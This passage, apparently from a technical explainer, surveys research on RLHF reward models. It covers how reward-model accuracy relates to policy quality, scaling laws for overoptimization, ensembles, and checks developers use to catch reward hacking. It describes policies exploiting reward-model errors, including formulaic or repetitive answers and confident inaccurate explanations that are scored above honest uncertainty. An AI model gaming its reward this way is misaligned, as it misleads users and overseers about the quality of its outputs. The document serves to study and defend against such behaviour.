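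These gains assume that the developer knows the gold order of all five responses. Wen and colleagues also simulated noisy Bradley–Terry labels with a fixed number of comparisons. Using more responses per prompt still helped best-of-n, although the benefit faded quickly when few comparisons were allowed. It gave no significant advantage for PPO.

A reward model can have a high average score over many kinds of prompts and still be weak on some of them. LMArena put the scores for six categories of prompts, such as coding and math, on a common scale. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the human ratings better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model wherever it is weak. This fits the theory, but the 0.80 may be partly luck, because they found it by comparing several ways of combining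 the categories on only nine reward models.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. After PPO training, three other reward models judged the answers. On all three tasks, the best policy was trained with a reward model that was not the most accurate.

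The researchers varied accuracy by changing how long they trained each reward model.

| Task | Training steps | Reward models' accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The reward models therefore differed in more than accuracy. Longer training can change the size of the scores and how often a model gives a positive one. Both affect PPO, which weighed the scores against a KL penalty in this experiment. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare with those in other studies, because they measure correct yes-or-no classifications. A factuality model was at least 64% accurate after two training steps, probably because one of the two classes was more common.

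Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. This explanation is unlikely because they measured accuracy on separate test data, where overfitting normally lowers it.

The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models they helped to assess. Any errors they shared with the most accurate reward models should have favored those models, but the opposite happened. Random errors could still have hidden the true ranking. If a judge is right about 70% of answers and gives one verdict on each of the 948 test questions, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two policies shrinks to 4 points in the judge's verdicts, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

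Chance alone could also produce the paradox. If 20 reward models were equally good, the most accurate one would rank first in only one experiment in 20 on average. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed and selected the best results from many combinations of reward model and training time. Their experiment shows that the most accurate checkpoint isn't always the best choice, but it is weak evidence that accuracy itself does harm.

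### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A less accurate reward model can have an advantage if its scores differ more between responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this using reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over a policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses.

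Suppose the policy writes a good response and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, for a reward variance of 0.25. A second scores them 0.55 and 0.45, for a variance of 0.0025. Both models are perfectly accurate, but policy-gradient training raises the probability of a response according to how far its score is above the policy's average. The good response is 0.5 above average with the first model and 0.05 above it with the second. Without a KL penalty, training with the second model therefore takes ten times as long to reach the same result.

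Multiplying the smaller scores by ten would remove this difference, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Reward variance then depends on how much of that scale a model uses for responses the policy writes. A reward model that gives gibberish −1 and every sensible answer about 0.5 has low reward variance for a policy that writes only sensible answers.

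Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

training time ≥ constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. This limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, and it doesn't depend on accuracy. In the proof, a low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly during training.

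They also prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with one that misorders almost every pair is fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response much higher than all the others. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and the speed depends on how often the policy already writes the good response. They stress that accurate reward models aren't bad in general, because at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

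In this theory, low reward variance slows the policy's improvement but doesn't push it toward bad responses. The variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

In the main experiment, a gold model called ArmoRM supplied the labels, and the policy was Pythia-2.8B. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order.

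| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy responses | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy responses | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy responses | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
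| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and the negative correlations largely reflect the model with artificially small gaps. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses fall together from row to row, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing those five only on UltraFeedback would have ranked them in nearly the opposite order.

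In the first two passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy. A high-variance reward model can therefore produce faster gains early on, but accuracy matters more as training continues.

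Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters and RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, on several Pythia and Llama policies. Different reward models gave the best results for different policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the gold score. High reward variance therefore speeds up optimization whether or not the reward model is accurate.

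### Reward models that look alike until PPO

Some newer reward models are language models that write a short rationale and then pick the better response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

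The rationales offered a possible explanation. If a user is upset about a failed presentation, for example, a reward model might correctly prefer the kinder response but give that response's bullet points as the reason. If the model does rely on bullet points, a policy can raise its reward by adding them without becoming kinder. Lai and colleagues used the language model Gemini-3-Pro to compare each rationale with a reference rationale. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the rationale failed this check in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

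The researchers combined the two requirements in a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the right response for a reason that matches the reference. They compared both this score and label accuracy with the policies' average performance on eight outside tests. The table also gives the correlations without RRM-32B, calculated from the published scores of the six other reward models.

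| Benchmark | Label accuracy | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score is the better predictor in every row, but most of its advantage comes from one reward model. The accuracies on HelpSteer3 also range only from 73% to 76%, so a single exception in the middle of that range strongly affects the correlation.

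In one comparison, the reward model's fidelity score fell but the policy trained with it did not get worse. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B further to predict labels, without checking its reasons, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% and its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy's average went from 59.1 to 59.4. Training the reward model on both labels and reasons raised the fidelity score to 54.0% and the policy's average to 61.7.

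The score also depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and judged the match. Its judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 53 rationales. But there can be more than one good reason for the same choice between a pair, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. A written rationale also may not show what determined the choice.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar exception. The benchmark contains pairs of well-written answers in which only one meets a particular user's needs. Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models to optimize a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model judged how well the policy's answers met those needs. The policy's average score before optimization was 0.136.

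| Reward model | Average accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy with both best-of-n and PPO. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy score is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The exception still matters because a developer can't tell in advance which reward model will be one.

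Ma and colleagues present the correlations as evidence for their benchmark because two older personalized benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or less. But with six reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these account for the choice of test questions, not the small number of reward models.

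All six reward models improved the policy with best-of-16, but two made it worse with PPO, run without a KL penalty. After PPO with InternLM2-20B, the policy's score on questions about arts and entertainment fell from 0.123 to 0.007.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports the same kind of split. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, where several people label each pair, and used a larger reward model as the gold model. They compared three standard methods:

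- a Bradley–Terry model trained on the share of people who preferred each response
- a Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority choice
- a Gaussian model, which predicts an average reward and a standard deviation for each response.

All three reward models gave similar gold scores with best-of-n. Under PPO, the policies trained with the majority-choice and Gaussian models soon deteriorated, while the policy trained with the model fitted to shares of people held up better. A developer could have anticipated this from accuracy on human preference pairs from PPE, where the shares model scored highest (59.3%, against 57.1% for majority choice and 57.7% for Gaussian), but not from accuracy on RewardBench, where it scored lowest (71.7%, against 75.9% and 73.2%).

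Majority labels record a narrow vote the same way as a unanimous one, and the paper shows that they lead to wider gaps between scores. Under a KL penalty, wider gaps have the same effect as a smaller β. The majority-choice model may therefore have done worse partly because its policy was optimized more.

The paper's method adds two quality thresholds, called anchors, to the Gaussian model. The anchors fix the scale of the model's predictions, which pairwise labels alone leave undetermined. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 50% chance of exceeding the higher one. Its average reward is 1, because it is equally likely to fall above or below 1. The 84% chance puts the lower threshold one standard deviation below the average, so the standard deviation is 2.

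The reward models with anchors gave the highest gold scores with best-of-n and remained stable under PPO. Selecting by a cautious estimate, the average minus part of the standard deviation, improved best-of-n further. However, the anchor labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, and some of the improvement may come from this extra information, which the three standard reward models lacked.

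### Why the findings differ

The correlations between accuracy and policy quality range from clearly positive to negative. The table mixes Pearson and Spearman correlations, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Main difference between reward models | Optimization | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of flipped labels | Best-of-1,280 / PPO | 0.75 / 0.61 |
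| Frick and colleagues | Nine public models | DPO | 0.71 on hard prompts |
| Lai and colleagues | Base model and training method | PPO | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | Six public models | Best-of-16 / PPO | 0.26 / 0.37 |
| Razin and colleagues | Source of training pairs, size of score gaps | Short policy-gradient run | −0.28 to −0.51 |

Some of the disagreement comes from how much the reward models differ in accuracy. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of r with policy quality in a varied set of reward models. In another set with k times the spread in accuracy and the same variation from other causes, the correlation is

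k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

If r is 0.75 and the spread is a third as large, the correlation falls to 0.35, even though a 10-point difference in accuracy predicts the same effect in both sets. This correlation is close to what Lai and colleagues found on HelpSteer3. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suggest that the first group may have been too similar in accuracy.

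Testing reward models on the policy's own responses mattered a great deal in the experiment by Razin and colleagues but not in the one by Wen and colleagues, probably because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which makes a reward model worse on responses from every source, so any reasonable test set gives a similar ranking. Razin and colleagues changed the source of the training pairs, which made some reward models better on the policy's responses and worse on UltraFeedback. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so a developer who compares them should expect the choice of test responses to matter.

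Stronger optimization gives a policy more opportunity to exploit errors that accuracy doesn't measure. DPO, the method behind the favorable human ratings, learns from a fixed set of responses written by the starting policy, so training doesn't search for new responses that the reward model overrates. PPO samples new responses throughout training, and the failures of RRM-32B, InternLM2-20B and the Gaussian model all occurred with PPO. LMArena notes that developers who use methods with a higher risk of overoptimization may need other measures.

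If the strength of optimization is the reason, a KL penalty should make accuracy a better predictor for PPO. Wen and colleagues found some support for this. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with β = 0.05, then fell slightly to 0.63 with β = 0.1. But as the penalty increased, the most accurate reward model became less likely to give the best policy. In the paper's main experiment, which used the same reward models, the correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.61. The two results without a penalty therefore differ by 0.13, almost as much as best-of-n and PPO differ in the main experiment, so the exact effect of the penalty remains uncertain.

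## Deciding how far to optimize and checking along the way

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in their gold-model experiments. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

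best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimization improves the policy at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as optimization continues. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 draws. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of gold score. Halving b would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

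The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The coefficient b fell smoothly as reward models grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimization. More training data also helped, but less regularly. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak.

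A KL limit that suits best-of-n won't suit PPO. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

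### How the number of labels limits the gain

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, not the logistic function. The formula comes from a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. Some of these responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, and p is the probability that any one response is suitable. A larger p means that labels collected for one prompt are more useful for others.

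The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first shows that a policy can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good the labels are. It starts from a general inequality, which holds for any quantity f:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the starting policy)

This follows from the solution to KL-penalized training. With β = 1, the best achievable value of "average f minus KL divergence" is exactly the logarithm on the right. Now let f be t × (true reward − its average), where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its reward is normally distributed and the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Substituting this and dividing by t gives

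gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second half limits what the labels can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels say nothing about the rest, whose expected reward stays at the average. A policy can therefore gain only by picking a good response among those that are both labeled and suitable. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so the gain can't exceed the expected advantage of the best of them. Let Z be that advantage, or zero if none is above average. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × advantage) over these responses, so

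average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

Because e^(t × average Z) is never larger than the average of e^(tZ), taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p = 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, about 600 labeled responses are suitable for a typical prompt, and the labels limit the gain to 3.58 standard deviations. With 3 million comparisons, the limit is 4.17, only 17% higher. The next table gives the limit in standard deviations.

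| KL budget K | 30,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons | 3 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2.87 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 2.87 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 3.58 | 4.17 |

At a KL divergence of 2 or 4, extra labels don't change the bound, because the policy hasn't moved far enough for them to matter. At 10, the number of labels limits the bound in every column. The limits from KL divergence and from labels are equal at K = log(1 + 2pM), which is 6.4 for 300,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 3 million. For best-of-n, these values correspond to about 1,600 and 16,000 draws, so ten times as many labels justify about ten times as many draws.

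A developer can't calculate a KL budget directly from the law, because nobody knows p for a real dataset, and increasing p tenfold has the same effect on the bound as collecting ten times as many labels. The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. If a developer has found the best KL divergence for one dataset, the law suggests adding about 2.3 nats for a dataset ten times as large.

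The paper also proves that a suitable dataset and reward model can achieve a gain of at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). As K and p√(2M) grow, the best achievable gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. This guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which at p = 0.001 takes at least 8 million comparisons, so it doesn't cover any column of the table.

### What noise changes

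The upper bound on the gain is the same for noisy and noiseless labels, because it depends on how many responses the labels cover, not on their reliability. Noise affects how much of that gain a developer can achieve. The proof uses M labels to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, then scores each response by its share of wins. With 1,000 responses, each share comes from 999 labels, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. As the number of responses grows, these errors shrink, and the response with the most wins becomes nearly as good as the best one. The gain therefore grows at the same rate as without noise.

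Noise does more harm when there are few labels. If a policy uses a single label to choose between two random responses, a correct label gives an average gain of 0.56 standard deviations. With Bradley–Terry noise that makes about 27% of labels wrong, the gain falls to 0.36, about two-thirds as much. In the paper's guarantee, noise reduces only the constant, which depends on the size of the noise relative to σ. The proof gives a very conservative estimate of that constant, so developers can't use it to predict the gain from a real dataset.

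To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, adding all 300 pairs from a prompt at once. They then tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

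In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold order. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score each growth formula explained (R²).

| Reward model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

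The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M. They are weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, because the two have a correlation of about 0.999 over this range of dataset sizes. The difference was statistically significant for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest one. The fits were almost as good when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of KL-penalized training, which reweighted the sampled responses without training a policy.

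The law doesn't seem to depend heavily on the assumption of normally distributed gold scores, since the scores in the experiment weren't quite normal. But each fit had two free constants, so the experiment tests the shape of the growth and not the predicted size of the gain. The researchers also used the gold score to choose the best n for each reward model, whereas a developer has to find it with a limited number of human judgments.

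### Why a fitted reward model can overoptimize

In the theory, the achievable gain levels off as the KL budget K increases but never falls. This is because the theory's reward model scores each response by averaging the true rewards it might have, weighted by their probability given the labels. For any policy, the expected score then equals the expected true reward. Increasing K never lowers the best expected score, so it never lowers the expected true reward either.

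A fitted reward model's scores usually aren't adjusted for how much evidence supports them. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Response A has an estimated reward of 2, based on many labels, with an error variance of 0.1. Response B has an estimated reward of 3, based on a few labels, with an error variance of 4. The model scores B higher, but given the data, the expected true reward is 2/1.1 = 1.8 for A and 3/5 = 0.6 for B. Further optimization finds more responses like B, which score highly because their estimates are poor.

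Nobody can calculate the ideal average for a real language model, and doing so would also require the right assumptions about how labelers make mistakes. If labelers favored longer answers and the calculation didn't account for this, the resulting reward model could still be overoptimized.

### Combining several reward models

Developers can look for poorly supported scores by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with ensembles of five in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, 25% of which were wrong in the noisy runs. All five models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds.

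The researchers combined the five models' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the average minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). For example, if the models score response A at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and response B at 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 8.0, then B has the higher average, 2.4 to 2.0. The other two methods rank A higher, unless the multiple of the variance is very small.

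| Combined score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | −1.5 |

One model's large mistake is enough to make B win on the average. The other two methods choose A.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with noiseless labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods did not. The 75% figure overstates the practical difference, since the ensembles' responses beat those of single models in about 58% of comparisons.

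With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gain. Using four or five reward models together worked better than using three. The results were similar when 35% of the labels were wrong.

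Validation loss, measured on held-out pairs, didn't predict which reward models would be overoptimized. Of five models trained on the same noiseless labels, the one with the highest loss withstood best-of-n optimization, while others with lower losses were overoptimized. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but most of their results were averages over several seeds. Validation loss may therefore help predict how a type of reward model will do on average, but not which individual models are safe to optimize.

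### Mistakes that ensemble members share

Combining reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose a reward model's errors have the same variance as the true reward, which gives a true accuracy of 75% if both are normally distributed. Averaging five models with independent errors raises accuracy to 87%. If half of the error variance is common to all five, averaging raises accuracy only to 79%, and even an unlimited number of models would reach only 80%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for KL-penalized training. As an ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the one trained on the true reward if the models' errors average out, but not if the models share a bias.

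In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each version. The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses in more than half of best-of-16 selections, on both the summarization and dialogue tasks.

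Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, but training the separately pretrained ensembles takes much more compute.

Even the more varied ensembles shared flaws. Optimizing summaries for factual accuracy made them too short, while optimizing them for overall quality made them too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. All the ensemble members had learned similar biases from the same labels, so their scores could agree and still be wrong.

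A developer who uses the lowest or median score also has to put the models on a common scale, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. If one model's scores for the wine question are all 5 points lower than the others', the lowest score will usually be from that model, and the other four will then have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

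Later researchers have tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a set of non-negative features, most of them close to zero, to stop the reward model from relying on many weak cues. After training on 40,000 comparisons, their model's label accuracy was 74.2%, against 69.9% for an ensemble and 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On a set of pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for their model and 0.49 for the ordinary one. In a best-of-n test, the ordinary model was overoptimized as KL grew, while theirs continued to track the gold score.

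### First check: fresh labels on the policy's own responses

None of these methods guarantees that a reward model will stay accurate as a policy is optimized against it, so developers also need to check the policy as it changes. The first check is to ask people to compare responses from the current policy, because these may no longer resemble the responses in the reward model's original test pairs.

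Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model agreed with 74% of labels on responses from their early models, 70% on responses selected by best-of-n, and 67% on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They trained the reward model on all three kinds of data, so agreement probably fell because it is harder to choose between good responses.

The developer should stop if the reward model does no better than chance on pairs where labelers still agree with one another, because its scores no longer help to choose between the policy's responses. A fall in label accuracy alone is not enough reason to stop. If label accuracy drops from 70% to 58% while agreement between two labelers drops from 73% to 60%, then true accuracy has fallen from about 76% to 65%, assuming normally distributed noise. Harmless errors can produce a fall that large, as the earlier best-of-64 example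 showed.

Fresh labels also help compare the current policy with an earlier version. If 25% of labels are wrong, a true win rate of 55% will appear as 52.5%, and distinguishing that from a tie takes about 1,600 labels. The run should stop if the earlier version wins by more than chance would explain.

When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy, the improvement was smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts the researchers had used to calculate the scores. Developers should therefore compare human judgments with reward-model scores on the same conversations.

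Retraining the reward model on fresh labels can make further optimization worthwhile. Bai and colleagues trained two policies using datasets of equal size, and crowdworkers preferred the one whose reward model had learned partly from the responses of optimized policies. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the gain. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very short rounds.

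### Second check: a reward model trained on separate data

Human labels are slow to collect, so a developer can use a second reward model to monitor the policy between rounds of labeling. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their comparisons. They optimized the policy against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did.

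The gap between the scores can be large even when the policy has improved. In that example, best-of-64 with a 75% accurate reward model raised the score by 3.3 standard deviations but the true reward by only 1.66. The score from an equally accurate second model with independent errors would also rise by 1.66. The warning sign is a second score that levels off or falls while the first keeps rising. The developer should then pause the run and collect human labels.

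The test misses mistakes that both models make. If the two models in the example above shared half of their error variance, the second score would rise by 2.5, although the true reward would still rise by only 1.66. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both of Anthropic's reward models started from language models pretrained on the same data, so the test may have understated the problem. A second model with different pretraining and labels from different people would be a better check. The developer should put both models on the same scale before comparing changes in score.

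### Third check: the true reward at several KL levels

The most direct way to find the peak is to estimate the true reward at several points along the curve. This requires judgments from outside the training labels, such as careful expert ratings or automatic tests of correctness.

The developer can make a first estimate before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the result of ideal KL-penalized training can be calculated from the starting policy's responses. The developer averages the true rewards, weighting each response by e^(score/β). Suppose four equally common responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and experts rate their true rewards at 0, 2, 3 and 1.

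| KL penalty β | KL divergence | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.08 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.49 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 2.84 | 1.25 |

The score rises throughout, but the true reward is already falling at β = 1. With a real policy, the developer would rate many responses to many prompts. The estimate becomes unreliable at high KL divergence because a few high-scoring responses carry nearly all the weight. The estimate also describes the best possible policy for each β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and DPO fell well short.

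During training, the developer can save versions of the policy at regular intervals of √KL and have experts rate a sample of responses from each. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues' formula can give an early estimate of where the peak is. If the gain is 0.8 at a KL divergence of 1 and 1.2 at a KL divergence of 4, then a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the expected peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25. If the second gain were 1.3 instead, the expected peak would be at about 10. Two points are therefore too few for a reliable estimate, and the developer should update it as new ratings arrive.

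The developer should stop the run when the estimated true reward has clearly fallen, or has stopped rising over several versions, even if the reward model's score is still improving. The developer can then return to the earlier version with the highest estimate, but should measure its true reward again on new prompts, because that estimate is likely to be too high by chance.

### Fourth check: a search for overrated responses

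Average ratings can miss a rare but dangerous flaw, so the developer should also examine the responses that the reward model scores highest. In the earlier example of one flawed response in 10,000, experts who checked 50 random responses would have a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw. If they instead checked the top-scoring response from each of 50 batches of 1,000, they would have a 99% chance. This requires generating 50,000 responses, but the experts still judge only 50. For best-of-n, the developer should use a larger n in this search than in the final product, so that experts can find problems before users do.

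The developer can also search for known weaknesses. Coste and colleagues found that PPO with a single reward model produced long, repetitive answers, including one that repeatedly described Seattle's airport as a "major hub". Tracking average length and formatting would reveal this trend early. People can also write misleading answers to test the reward model. Bai and colleagues' reward models scored a detailed but subtly inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of not knowing.

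If experts find a dangerous response among the highest-scoring ones, the developer should stop the run even if the average true reward is still rising, because further optimization is likely to make that response more common. The developer should then correct the reward model with new labels for similar responses, repeat the search, and resume from a version of the policy saved before the problem appeared.
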